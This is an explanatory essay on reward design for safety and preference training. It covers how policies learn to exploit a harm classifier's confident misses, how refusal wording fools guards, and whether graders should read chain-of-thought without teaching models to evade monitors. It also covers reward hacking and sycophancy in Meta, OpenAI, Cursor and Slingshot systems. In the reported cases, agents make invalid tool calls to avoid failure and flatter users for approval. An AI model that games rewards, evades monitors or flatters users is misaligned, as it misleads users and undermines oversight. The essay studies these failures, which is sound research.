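As training removes the harm that the classifier detects, the remaining harm will tend to be the kind it misses, even if the policy never learns to exploit the classifier. To tell whether it has, a developer needs both the share of harmful responses that are confident misses and their amount, as a fraction of all responses to harmful prompts. Here are invented figures for 1,000 such responses:

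| | Harmful responses | Confident misses | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 150 | 15 | 10% | 1.5% |
| After training, policy A | 40 | 8 | 20% | 0.8% |
| After training, policy B | 40 | 24 | 60% | 2.4% |

Policies A and B are equally harmful in total, and both are much safer than before training. Confident misses now make up a larger share of the harmful answers from both, but policy A writes about half as many confident misses as before, while policy B writes more. *Jev-as-a-Reward* calls the first pattern concentration and the second escape. If the developer also uses the classifier to filter answers after release, confident misses are the harmful answers that reach users, so policy B would expose users to more harm than the model did before training.

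Measuring either number takes human labels or a reference judge, because the classifier rates every confident miss as safe.

### Jev before training

The study applies these measures to Jev, a commercial judge that outputs a probability instead of text for a fixed yes/no question. The researchers used the question of whether a response meaningfully helps cause harm, and took the probability of "yes" as p. They treated a verdict as confident if p was below 0.07 or at least 0.93, because Jev's verdicts in those ranges were at least 95% accurate on 100 calibration responses.

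On 1,609 other responses from WildGuard's human-labelled test set, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful ones and never confidently flagged a harmless one. All its confident errors therefore favour a policy that writes harmful answers.

Jev was also well calibrated on this data, with an average gap of 1.4 percentage points between its probabilities and the actual frequencies. Good calibration is compatible with the misses. Jev gave about 1,300 confident verdicts, so 30 errors are only 2.3% of them, less than the 7% error rate that 93% confidence implies. But only a sixth of the responses were harmful, so the same 30 errors make up 11.2% of the harmful responses.

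When the researchers tightened the definition of a confident verdict to require 99% confidence, confident misses fell to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but the share of uncertain verdicts rose from 19.4% to 63%. A developer would have to pay for a stronger judge to check all the uncertain verdicts.

### Six rewards

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step. The training pool was 40% harmful prompts, 30% borderline questions and 30% general instructions. None of the rewards used a trained preference model. On prompts that weren't harmful, the basic reward was one minus the probability that the response was a refusal.

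| Condition | Reward on harmful prompts | Reward on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 − p, from Jev | Basic |
| Yes/no | 1 if Jev's p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | Basic |
| Delegation | 1 − p if Jev is confident, otherwise a yes/no verdict from GPT-4o mini | Basic |
| Language-model verdict | A yes/no verdict from GPT-4o mini | Basic |
| Probability plus helpfulness | 1 − p, from Jev | Jev's helpfulness score minus the probability of refusal |
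| WildGuard | 1 − p, from WildGuard | Basic, from WildGuard |

Each condition ran with two random seeds per policy, but the yes/no and WildGuard conditions ran only on Llama. Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b served as reference judges. The researchers compared the first 50 steps of each run with steps 150 to 299.

In 11 runs, including the helpfulness runs and three with different optimisation settings, the reward on harmful prompts was Jev's probability. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the amount of confidently passed harm fell in all 11, and seven of the falls were statistically significant, but the share rose in nine. By gpt-oss's labels, the amount fell in ten.

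The yes/no reward used the same judge but had the opposite effect. These are Qwen3Guard's figures for the main Llama runs:

| Reward and run | Harmful responses | Share passed | Amount passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability, second | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Yes/no, first | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
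| Yes/no, second | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

In both runs with the probability reward, total harm fell by 71%, but harm that the classifier passed fell by 64% in one and by only 25% in the other. With the yes/no reward, total harm also fell, but harm that the classifier passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points, and both increases were significant. A developer who tracked only total harm would have concluded that the yes/no reward was working.

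### Why the yes/no reward did worse

GRPO provides no learning signal when all the rewards in a group are equal. On Llama, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had equal rewards under the yes/no condition, compared with 70–75% under the probability condition.

Suppose a group has seven refusals with p = 0.01 and one harmful answer with p = 0.06, which the judge confidently but wrongly passes. The yes/no reward gives all eight responses 1, so all the advantages are zero. With the probability reward, the harmful answer gets 0.94 and the refusals get 0.99, which GRPO turns into advantages of −2.65 and +0.38. Training therefore still discourages the harmful answer, because the judge rates it slightly riskier than a refusal. GRPO magnifies tiny differences in reward, which is harmful when every response is safe but useful here.

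This probably explains much of the result, although the study did not test it directly. The researchers also say that a yes/no reward makes the few remaining signals too large. In the first 50 steps, yes/no rewards in the groups that carried a signal had a standard deviation of about 0.41, compared with 0.06 for the probability reward. But the researchers normalised rewards within each group during training, which should remove most of that difference.

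The evidence against yes/no rewards comes from only two runs of one model. When GPT-4o mini gave yes/no verdicts on some or all of the responses, the classifier passed more harmful answers in all four Llama runs and fewer in all four Qwen runs, but none of these changes was significant. No Qwen run used Jev's yes/no reward.

A later breakdown of the Llama runs showed a significant rise in harmful answers that the classifier passed only on medical and mental-health prompts. With Jev's yes/no reward, the share of such answers rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points on these prompts and by 1.1 and 1.2 points on the rest. Health prompts made up only a tenth of the harmful prompts, so the others still account for more than half of the overall rise. gpt-oss's judgments showed no significant change on health prompts, so this result may depend on how Qwen3Guard judges health advice.

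### Refusals that go on to answer

A probability reward did not prevent the problem when WildGuard provided the probability. By Qwen3Guard's labels, harmful responses fell from 8.8% to 0.4% in one run and from 10.1% to 0.6% in the other, and those that WildGuard confidently passed stayed at around 0.2%. By gpt-oss's labels, however, the harmful responses that WildGuard confidently passed rose significantly in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%, and less clearly in the other, from 1.18% to 1.54%.

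Most of the responses behind this rise opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. No human checked them, but the pattern matches a weakness that *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found in many guards.

One study examined two datasets that developers use to train guards, including WildGuard's. The WildGuard dataset contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. About half are refusals, and every refusal is labeled harmless. This is because developers usually collect harmless responses from safety-trained models, which often refuse, and harmful ones from models without that training. The labels may all be correct, but the data has no examples of responses that combine refusal wording with harmful content, so a guard can learn that refusal wording means a response is safe.

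To test this, Feng and colleagues added refusal wording to harmful responses without changing the harmful content. They tested nine guards from six families, and many often reclassified the responses from harmful to harmless. Adding neutral sentences instead had much less effect on the most vulnerable guards. Guards trained on the two datasets were the most affected overall, and smaller versions of a guard were generally more affected than larger ones.

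Two guards trained on data from Aegis2 were much less sensitive. That dataset includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, some of which explain the danger or offer other help instead of simply refusing. The comparison suggests that the training data made the difference but doesn't prove it, because these guards also differ from the others in other ways.

A policy trained against a guard can produce the combination missing from the guard's training data. In the WildGuard runs, nothing in the reward favoured helpful answers to harmful prompts, so the policy may simply have changed the beginning of its answers faster than the rest. A composite reward with a preference score could make this worse by also rewarding the harmful content. A refusal penalty isn't a reliable fix, because Feng and colleagues found that refusal wording often changes whether a guard labels a response harmful without making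 the guard label it a refusal.

### What the benchmarks show

The researchers also tested the policies on five benchmarks, including OR-Bench's hard subset for over-refusal. HarmBench measures how often a policy gives a harmful answer to 300 harmful requests. On AlpacaEval, gpt-oss compared each policy's answers to 805 ordinary instructions with those of its starting model, so 50% means no change. These are the results on those three benchmarks at the end of training, with the two runs in order:

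| Policy and reward | HarmBench, harmful answers | OR-Bench hard, refusals | AlpacaEval, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Probability | 4.0% / 15.3% | 25.6% / 15.7% | 22.7% / 34.1% |
| Probability plus helpfulness | 1.7% / 3.3% | 42.8% / 22.9% | 59.4% / 53.2% |
| Yes/no | 16.3% / 16.7% | 9.0% / 24.0% | 27.5% / 33.9% |
| WildGuard | 4.0% / 6.3% | 59.1% / 19.6% | 40.3% / 45.2% |
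| Qwen, before training | 24.0% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Probability | 5.3% / 4.7% | 47.8% / 76.9% | 16.8% / 19.7% |
| Probability plus helpfulness | 2.7% / 11.7% | 70.2% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 46.5% |

Without a helpfulness term, both policies got much worse at ordinary tasks. The reward on ordinary prompts only discouraged refusing, so a short, poor answer could score as well as a good one. Llama's average answer on AlpacaEval shrank from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other. Adding the helpfulness term recovered most of the loss on Qwen, made Llama better than its starting model, and mostly kept the safety gains.

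The helpfulness term did not solve over-refusal. Three of the four runs that used it refused more of OR-Bench's hard subset than the starting models did, even though some of the borderline training prompts came from OR-Bench. The two Qwen runs refused 70.2% and 26.6% of the subset, so the random seed may matter more than the reward.

The problem with the yes/no reward does not show up on HarmBench, where that reward lowered harmful answers from 28.7% to about 16.5%. HarmBench results also varied widely during training. In the second probability run on Llama, the policy gave harmful answers to 1.3% of requests at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300. In one run with GPT-4o mini's verdicts, the rate fell from 73.0% at step 100 to 1.7% at step 200. With swings this large and only two seeds, small differences between the final policies mean very little.

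### How much of the missed harm was real

Reference judges make mistakes too, so two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with the probability reward. Jev had confidently passed 60 of these responses that Qwen3Guard had rated unsafe or controversial. The final human label was harmful for only eight of the 60 (13.3%, 95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%). Of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had rated unsafe, people confirmed two.

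Qwen3Guard may therefore overstate by a factor of seven to nine how many harmful answers the classifier confidently passes. The downward trend could still be right if that factor stayed constant throughout training, but the audit can't test this because it covers only the end of the runs.

Reference judges can also miss harm. Human reviewers found two more harmful responses among 98 that both Jev and Qwen3Guard had called safe. The researchers estimate that about 0.1% of all responses that both call safe are harmful. Because this group contains the vast majority of responses, that rate represents roughly as much harm as reviewers confirmed among the responses that Jev passed but Qwen3Guard called unsafe. Each estimate depends on only two harmful responses, so both are very rough.

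The two annotators didn't agree well with each other either (κ = 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When they disagreed, the researchers used the label of one designated annotator. The share of the 60 confident misses counted as harmful would have been 33.3% if a harmful label from either annotator had been enough, and zero if both had been required.

### Mistakes that judges share

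Adding a second judge helps most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. On WildGuard's test set, Jev confidently missed 30 harmful responses. Llama Guard 3 also confidently missed 15 of them, and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors had been independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about three. The overlap may come from similar training data, or from responses that are hard for any judge. Some of the human labels could also be wrong, in which case judges that correctly passed a harmless response would be counted as missing a harmful one.

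More capable models may not avoid these errors. In the audit, people labelled ten of Jev's confident passes harmful. GPT-4o mini flagged none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged the same single response. But only one of the two annotators for each response labelled it harmful, so the models may have agreed with the other annotator rather than missed obvious harm. The overlap on WildGuard's test set is better evidence of shared errors, because it covers more responses and uses labels from outside the study. *Jev-as-a-Reward* also cites Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch, who found that inexpensive language-model judges repeat over 85% of the most confident errors made by judges like Jev.

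### Which safeguards are worth using

Using the judge's probability p directly as the reward is the easiest safeguard, because it takes no more work than converting p to a yes/no verdict. The evidence for it is limited but fits with how GRPO works. It can't help when the judge gives a harmful answer a lower p than a refusal, and the WildGuard runs suggest that it isn't enough with some judges. The researchers did not test rewards with three or five levels, so they don't know how fine the scale has to be.

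A developer should use at least two reference judges to measure the harm that a classifier passes. With Qwen3Guard as the only judge, the WildGuard runs would have shown no sign of escape. The judges should come from different developers and, if possible, be trained on different data, though they may still share errors. Disagreement between them is a good reason for human review of the responses.

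Human audits aren't affected by model errors, but 200 labels are too few to measure a rare event, especially when the annotators disagree this much. With random sampling, a developer would need about 1,000 responses each from the start and end of training to have a fair chance of distinguishing a rate of 1.5% from one of 0.5%. Sampling mostly responses that the judges disagree about would require fewer labels, as long as the sample also includes some that every judge passes. Clearer guidelines and more annotators per response would probably help as much as a larger sample.

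A new version of the judge can change which harmful answers it passes, so the checks need repeating. Rescoring 4,324 test responses with the new version of Jev cost 14 cents, and the two versions agreed on at least 98.2% of the verdicts in each dataset. The new version still had 29 confident misses. The researchers kept the old confidence threshold of 0.93 because it still met their accuracy rule. Choosing the threshold again would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two calibration responses.

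These fixed tests aren't sufficient because they can't show what a policy will learn to write. The researchers recommend another training run after a version update, and a new human audit as well if the developer switches judges. The only criterion they set in advance was the rule for choosing the threshold. They drew the others from their results, so the same runs can't confirm that the full procedure works.

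Retraining the classifier on its misses is the most direct remedy, but the study did not test it. The results for the Aegis2 guards suggest that more varied safe examples help, and harmful examples with refusal wording would presumably help too. But misses are hard to find and label, and the retrained classifier may have new ones. Feng and colleagues reduced the refusal-wording problem without retraining, by switching off a small part of each guard's network. On WildGuard's test set, this cut the failures caused by refusal wording at the start of a response by 79% on average across seven guards, and hardly changed their average F1. They have not trained a policy against the modified guards, which might have other weaknesses that a policy could exploit.

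An ensemble combines several classifiers, for example by using the highest p that any of them gives. Adding Llama Guard 3 to Jev would remove the confident pass from at most 15 of Jev's 30 confident misses. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, it would remove about 27. Halving the misses would still be useful, but training would then favour the harmful answers that both classifiers pass. Using the highest p also combines the false alarms of every classifier, which encourages refusal. A classifier that is part of the reward can no longer serve as an independent reference judge. The study did not train a policy against an ensemble, so the benefit is unknown.

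Sending only the uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge is cheaper than using an ensemble, but it doesn't catch harmful responses that the classifier confidently passes. In the audit, GPT-4o mini caught seven of the nine harmful responses that Jev was unsure about, but it also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight and flagged 25.8%. Training Llama with GPT-4o mini's verdicts on uncertain responses increased refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset in both runs but did not clearly improve safety.

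Developers disagree about whether the classifier should also score the policy's reasoning. The rule in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* scores it, and the Qwen team cites a growing need to moderate the reasoning that models include in their output. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, take the opposite position. OpenAI wants to keep automated graders from seeing the reasoning so that models don't learn to evade monitors that read it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. A penalty on harmful reasoning could teach the policy to leave that intention out. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports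 that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over their reasoning even without such a penalty, and expects monitoring to become harder as models improve. Scoring the reasoning makes more sense if users can read it, because harmful instructions are as dangerous there as in the answer. If the developer keeps the reasoning private and relies on it to detect misconduct, OpenAI's rule seems safer.

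## Drift from what users prefer

Besides exploiting the risk score, a policy can drift from what people want. How bad the drift looks depends on what "human preference" means, and developers use the term in at least three ways.

Most reward models learn rater preference, the choices that paid annotators make between responses, usually under written guidelines. Products record user reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a heart emoji or a return visit the next day. Considered preference is what users would endorse on reflection, once they knew how the advice had turned out. It is probably the closest to a user's interests, but no product records it directly.

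Suppose a user describes a quarrel with their sister and asks who was in the wrong. A rater whose guidelines call for balance may choose an answer that explains the sister's side, while the user may give a heart to one that sides with them. A year later, the user might wish the chatbot had suggested an apology.

### Heavy penalties and stale scores

A heavy risk term can cause drift from all of these. In the cleaning-products example, setting ν = 30 gives the refusal a higher reward than the partial answer, even though the four-point gap in h means that about 98% of raters would choose the partial answer. Users would presumably agree with the raters, and they probably wouldn't change their minds on reflection.

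A preference score can also go out of date. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The September 2024 reward model picked the response that annotators preferred in 72.5% of comparisons from that month's batch of data. On the October, November and December batches, it did so in only 56–58%. When annotators chatted with the characters instead of judging recorded conversations, its accuracy fell from 61% to 50–51%, about as good as guessing.

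The annotators' guidelines barely changed over those months, so the likely cause is a change in the conversations and the models' responses. Adding the newer data raised accuracy on the December batch to 74% for recorded conversations and 67% for live ones. If Meta had kept the September model, training would still have raised h, but each point of h would have corresponded to much less real preference. With ν fixed, each point would still have offset the same amount of risk.

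Training on old prompts also gives worse results. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on prompts from its latest traffic and, separately, on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In a live test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement per active user and scored 1.6% higher on a measure of how regularly people used the product.

### Meta's heart reactions

Adding a component to a composite reward can upset a balance that worked before. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) added one in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They argue that expert annotators often don't share the goals and values of ordinary users, and that models should learn from users' own reactions. In Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, users can press and hold a message to add a heart. About 0.1% of messages receive one.

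Han and colleagues chose hearts because they correlated with user retention. When the share of hearts on a new user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for how heavily people used the chatbot on the first day. But someone who likes a chatbot will tend both to give hearts and to come back, so the correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay.

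The reaction predictor is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, although most of those users probably had no complaint. The predictor's average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in hearts in live tests. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues expected it to improve only tone and style.

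They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The reward for each version put a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward model, which learned from annotators' comparisons, and 0.3 on a safety reward model. Only the weight on the reaction predictor differed. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness scores and the rates of violations and false refusals come from separate test sets.

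| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the reaction predictor | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart reactions, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At the baseline rate, a million prompts yield about 1,000 hearts, so the aggressive version received about 280 more. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and under 1% to 19% for the moderate version. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even when one person sent several.

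Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages depend on where the reward scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary, so the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 points is more informative. If a point is a unit of log-odds, raters would choose a typical baseline response over a typical one from the aggressive version about 56% of the time.

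Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The policy learned to end conversations. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. The aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly to a user who typed gibberish.

The word itself can't explain much of the gain. If an extra 2% of messages earn hearts at double the usual rate, total hearts rise by only about 2%. Most of the 28% presumably came from the warmer tone that Han and colleagues noticed, and the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. They report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But both versions produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, so the moderate one had probably learned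 a milder form of the same behavior.

The reaction predictor sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely give a heart to an answer that refuses their request. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier hardly helped. Han and colleagues left the biased examples in and relied on the safety reward to counter them, so that reward had to correct the preference signal as well as discourage harm.

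In a weighted sum, that correction requires a higher ν, which then applies to every other prompt as well. Suppose the right response to a request is a refusal with p = 0.02, and the alternative is a harmful answer with p = 0.90. If users' dislike lowers the refusal's preference score by two points, ν has to rise by 2/0.88, or about 2.3, to restore the original reward gap between the two responses.

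The correction seems to have been incomplete, since safety scores fell in both versions. One reason may be that the two reward models scored responses to different prompts. The safety model's prompts were adversarial, while the reaction predictor's came from the product, where the reward gave no credit for a proper refusal. Han and colleagues' simpler explanation is that optimising for hearts leaves less room to improve anything else. Adding a weight of 0.3 for hearts reduces safety's share of the total weight from 30% to 23%. Neither reason explains why tripling the weight on hearts made safety no worse, and differences of this size could be noise.

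They concluded that the moderate weight struck a reasonable balance and that trying several weights was an effective way to limit the problem. They also suggested replacing the weight with a gate that rewards hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, but left that to later work.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. It released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

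OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

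Two new signals can each pass a test when added alone but reverse the primary reward's preference when added together. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and each new signal favours the flattering answer by 0.6 points. The frank answer still leads by 0.4 points with either signal alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 with both, even though the primary reward and its weight haven't changed.

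OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it hasn't published the reward weights or an experiment that removes one change at a time. The explanation is plausible, and the Meta results show that a modest weight on user reactions can change a model's manner, but it is unknown how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy. The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and general usefulness, and the safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. A risk score would probably have missed the problem too, since a guard classifier detects categories of harmful content, and an answer that praises a bad decision often contains none.

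The remaining evidence conflicted. The small group of users who tried the update in a live test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when live tests look good.

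In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That may not be enough if it measures long-term satisfaction by whether people come back. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that a version known internally as "HH" won the live tests because users returned more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic.

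### How newer systems use reactions

Nie and colleagues at Meta were more cautious. Their goal was engagement, but they used annotators' preferences as the main reward. They also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but decided that these were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, the same pattern that produced Meta AI's goodbyes. They also react to the final answer rather than to a useful clarifying question before it, so the predictor scores long answers above questions. The predictors' scores also reflected how satisfied the user already was, not the quality of the latest response.

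The final recipe used these predictors only to help choose examples for supervised training. This limits how far the policy can exploit them, because selection can only pick from responses a model has already written.

Annotators' preferences didn't prevent over-optimisation either. Version 12 of the model beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to the reward model trained on user traffic, but in only 43.7% according to the one trained on internal conversations. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat win rates above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. The rule is based on a handful of releases, but disagreement between the two reward models would be a useful warning sign whatever the threshold.

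Some drift has causes other than the reward. In another experiment, every emoji was removed from responses before scoring, so the reward couldn't favour emojis directly. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The policy was apparently copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and the remedy was to clean up the prompts.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a composite reward for Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. A model predicts 39 signals from the user, such as agreeing, complaining, gaining an insight or returning within days, and the reward is a weighted sum of these predictions.

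Zhu and colleagues tried ten sets of weights on simulated users. Rewarding agreement alone raised predicted return visits 95% as much as their preferred composite of 26 signals did. Signs of distress also fell, but users wrote shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that they were disclosing less rather than feeling better. A developer who measured only return visits and distress would have approved a sycophantic therapist. Rewarding long messages increased distress and rumination. The composite raised appreciation and positive feeling and left distress about the same.

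For three weeks, Slingshot gave about 6,700 real users a policy trained with the composite reward and compared them with a similar number using the existing policy. The share who returned after a day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who returned after a week rose by 2.60. Appreciation, insight and positive feeling also rose. This is good evidence that developers can train on users' reactions without making the chatbot obviously flattering, but weaker evidence that doing so serves users' interests. Symptom questionnaires were impractical at that scale, and users' agreement with the chatbot also rose.

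User signals may work better when people can check the result. Cursor, a maker of programming tools, trains its coding agent on live responses from users and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Keeping an edit reflects considered preference better than clicking a heart does, because the user has had a chance to see whether the code works.

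Even so, the agent found loopholes. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less forgiving than a simulated benchmark and that each loophole amounts to a bug report. That seems reasonable for broken code, which users notice, but less so for flattery, which the people it misleads tend to like.

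### Who should set the weight

Developers set the weight ν in nearly every system described here, and someone has to take responsibility for it. OpenAI says that interpreting user feedback correctly is ultimately its job. Much of the harm a risk score covers also falls on people who never use the product and can't rate its answers. If users set the weight themselves, one who wanted help with fraud would presumably set it to zero. Outsiders can at least criticise a written policy.

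But developers also earn money from engagement. The Decoder, again citing the New York Times, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT. Developers also define harm differently, as the disagreements between guards show. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their weights by hand and picked the released version by their own value judgement. Their one attempt to derive weights from data, based on how closely each signal correlated with return visits, gave a smaller predicted gain than rewarding agreement alone.

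Leaving the weight to raters has practical advantages. Raters can read an answer carefully, flag a needless refusal and notice flattery if the guidelines tell them to look for it. Nie and colleagues prefer raters' judgements because a developer can control the quality and mix of the data, whereas user signals stay noisy even after heavy filtering. But raters are not fully independent, because the developer writes their guidelines. They also don't live with the consequences of the advice, and they may reward agreement too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out formally how optimising a reward learned from labellers' comparisons can make a model endorse users' false beliefs more often.

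The argument for following users' preferences is that the product exists to serve them and they know their own purposes. Han and colleagues add that users' reactions outnumber the labels any annotation team could produce. Heart reactions come from a small and unusual sample of conversations, but better signals could reduce that problem. The more basic objection is that even sincere approval can be a poor measure of people's interests.

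*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. The 11 leading models in the study endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. On seven-point scales, those who used the sycophantic chatbot scored about a point higher on believing they were in the right and half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

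Training on those ratings, or on return visits, would favour the chatbot that left people less willing to make up. The experiment shows that approval can rise while people's judgement about their own conflicts gets worse, which rules out approval as the only standard. It measured intentions right after the conversation, so it doesn't show what participants later did or whether they came to regret it. A few would probably still have preferred the flattering chatbot.

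Separate settings for each user or deployment would avoid forcing one answer on everybody. In its first post about GPT-4o, OpenAI says that no single default can suit 500 million weekly users, and proposes a choice of personalities and more democratic input into the defaults. A poison-control service and a homework app for children have good reasons to use different values of ν. Cursor is exploring versions of its agent for particular organisations. The technical obstacles are modest in some designs. Because Ash's model predicts each signal separately, a developer can change the weights without retraining the predictor, although a policy trained on the old weights would need retraining.

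Personal settings risk giving the most flattery to the people it harms most. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) cites work by Williams and colleagues, who found that models trained by reinforcement learning on user feedback learned to target susceptible users when the models could see users' traits, and it reproduces that result in its own experiments. When the traits are hidden, training in theory aims at an average over the different kinds of user. A setting that a user chooses, or that a system infers from past reactions, supplies the information that makes targeting possible.

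One option is to divide the decision among several parties instead of setting a single weight. Users can reasonably choose how warm or blunt a chatbot is, and an organisation can decide how much technical detail its staff need. The weight on harm to third parties shouldn't depend on the approval of the person asking, so the developer or a regulator would have to set a minimum for it. Sycophancy is the hardest case because the main harm is to the user who asks for it. A developer could let users choose a supportive tone and still reward the model for telling them when they are wrong. Raters or experts would have to judge whether the model does this, since heart reactions and return visits are likely to favour agreement.
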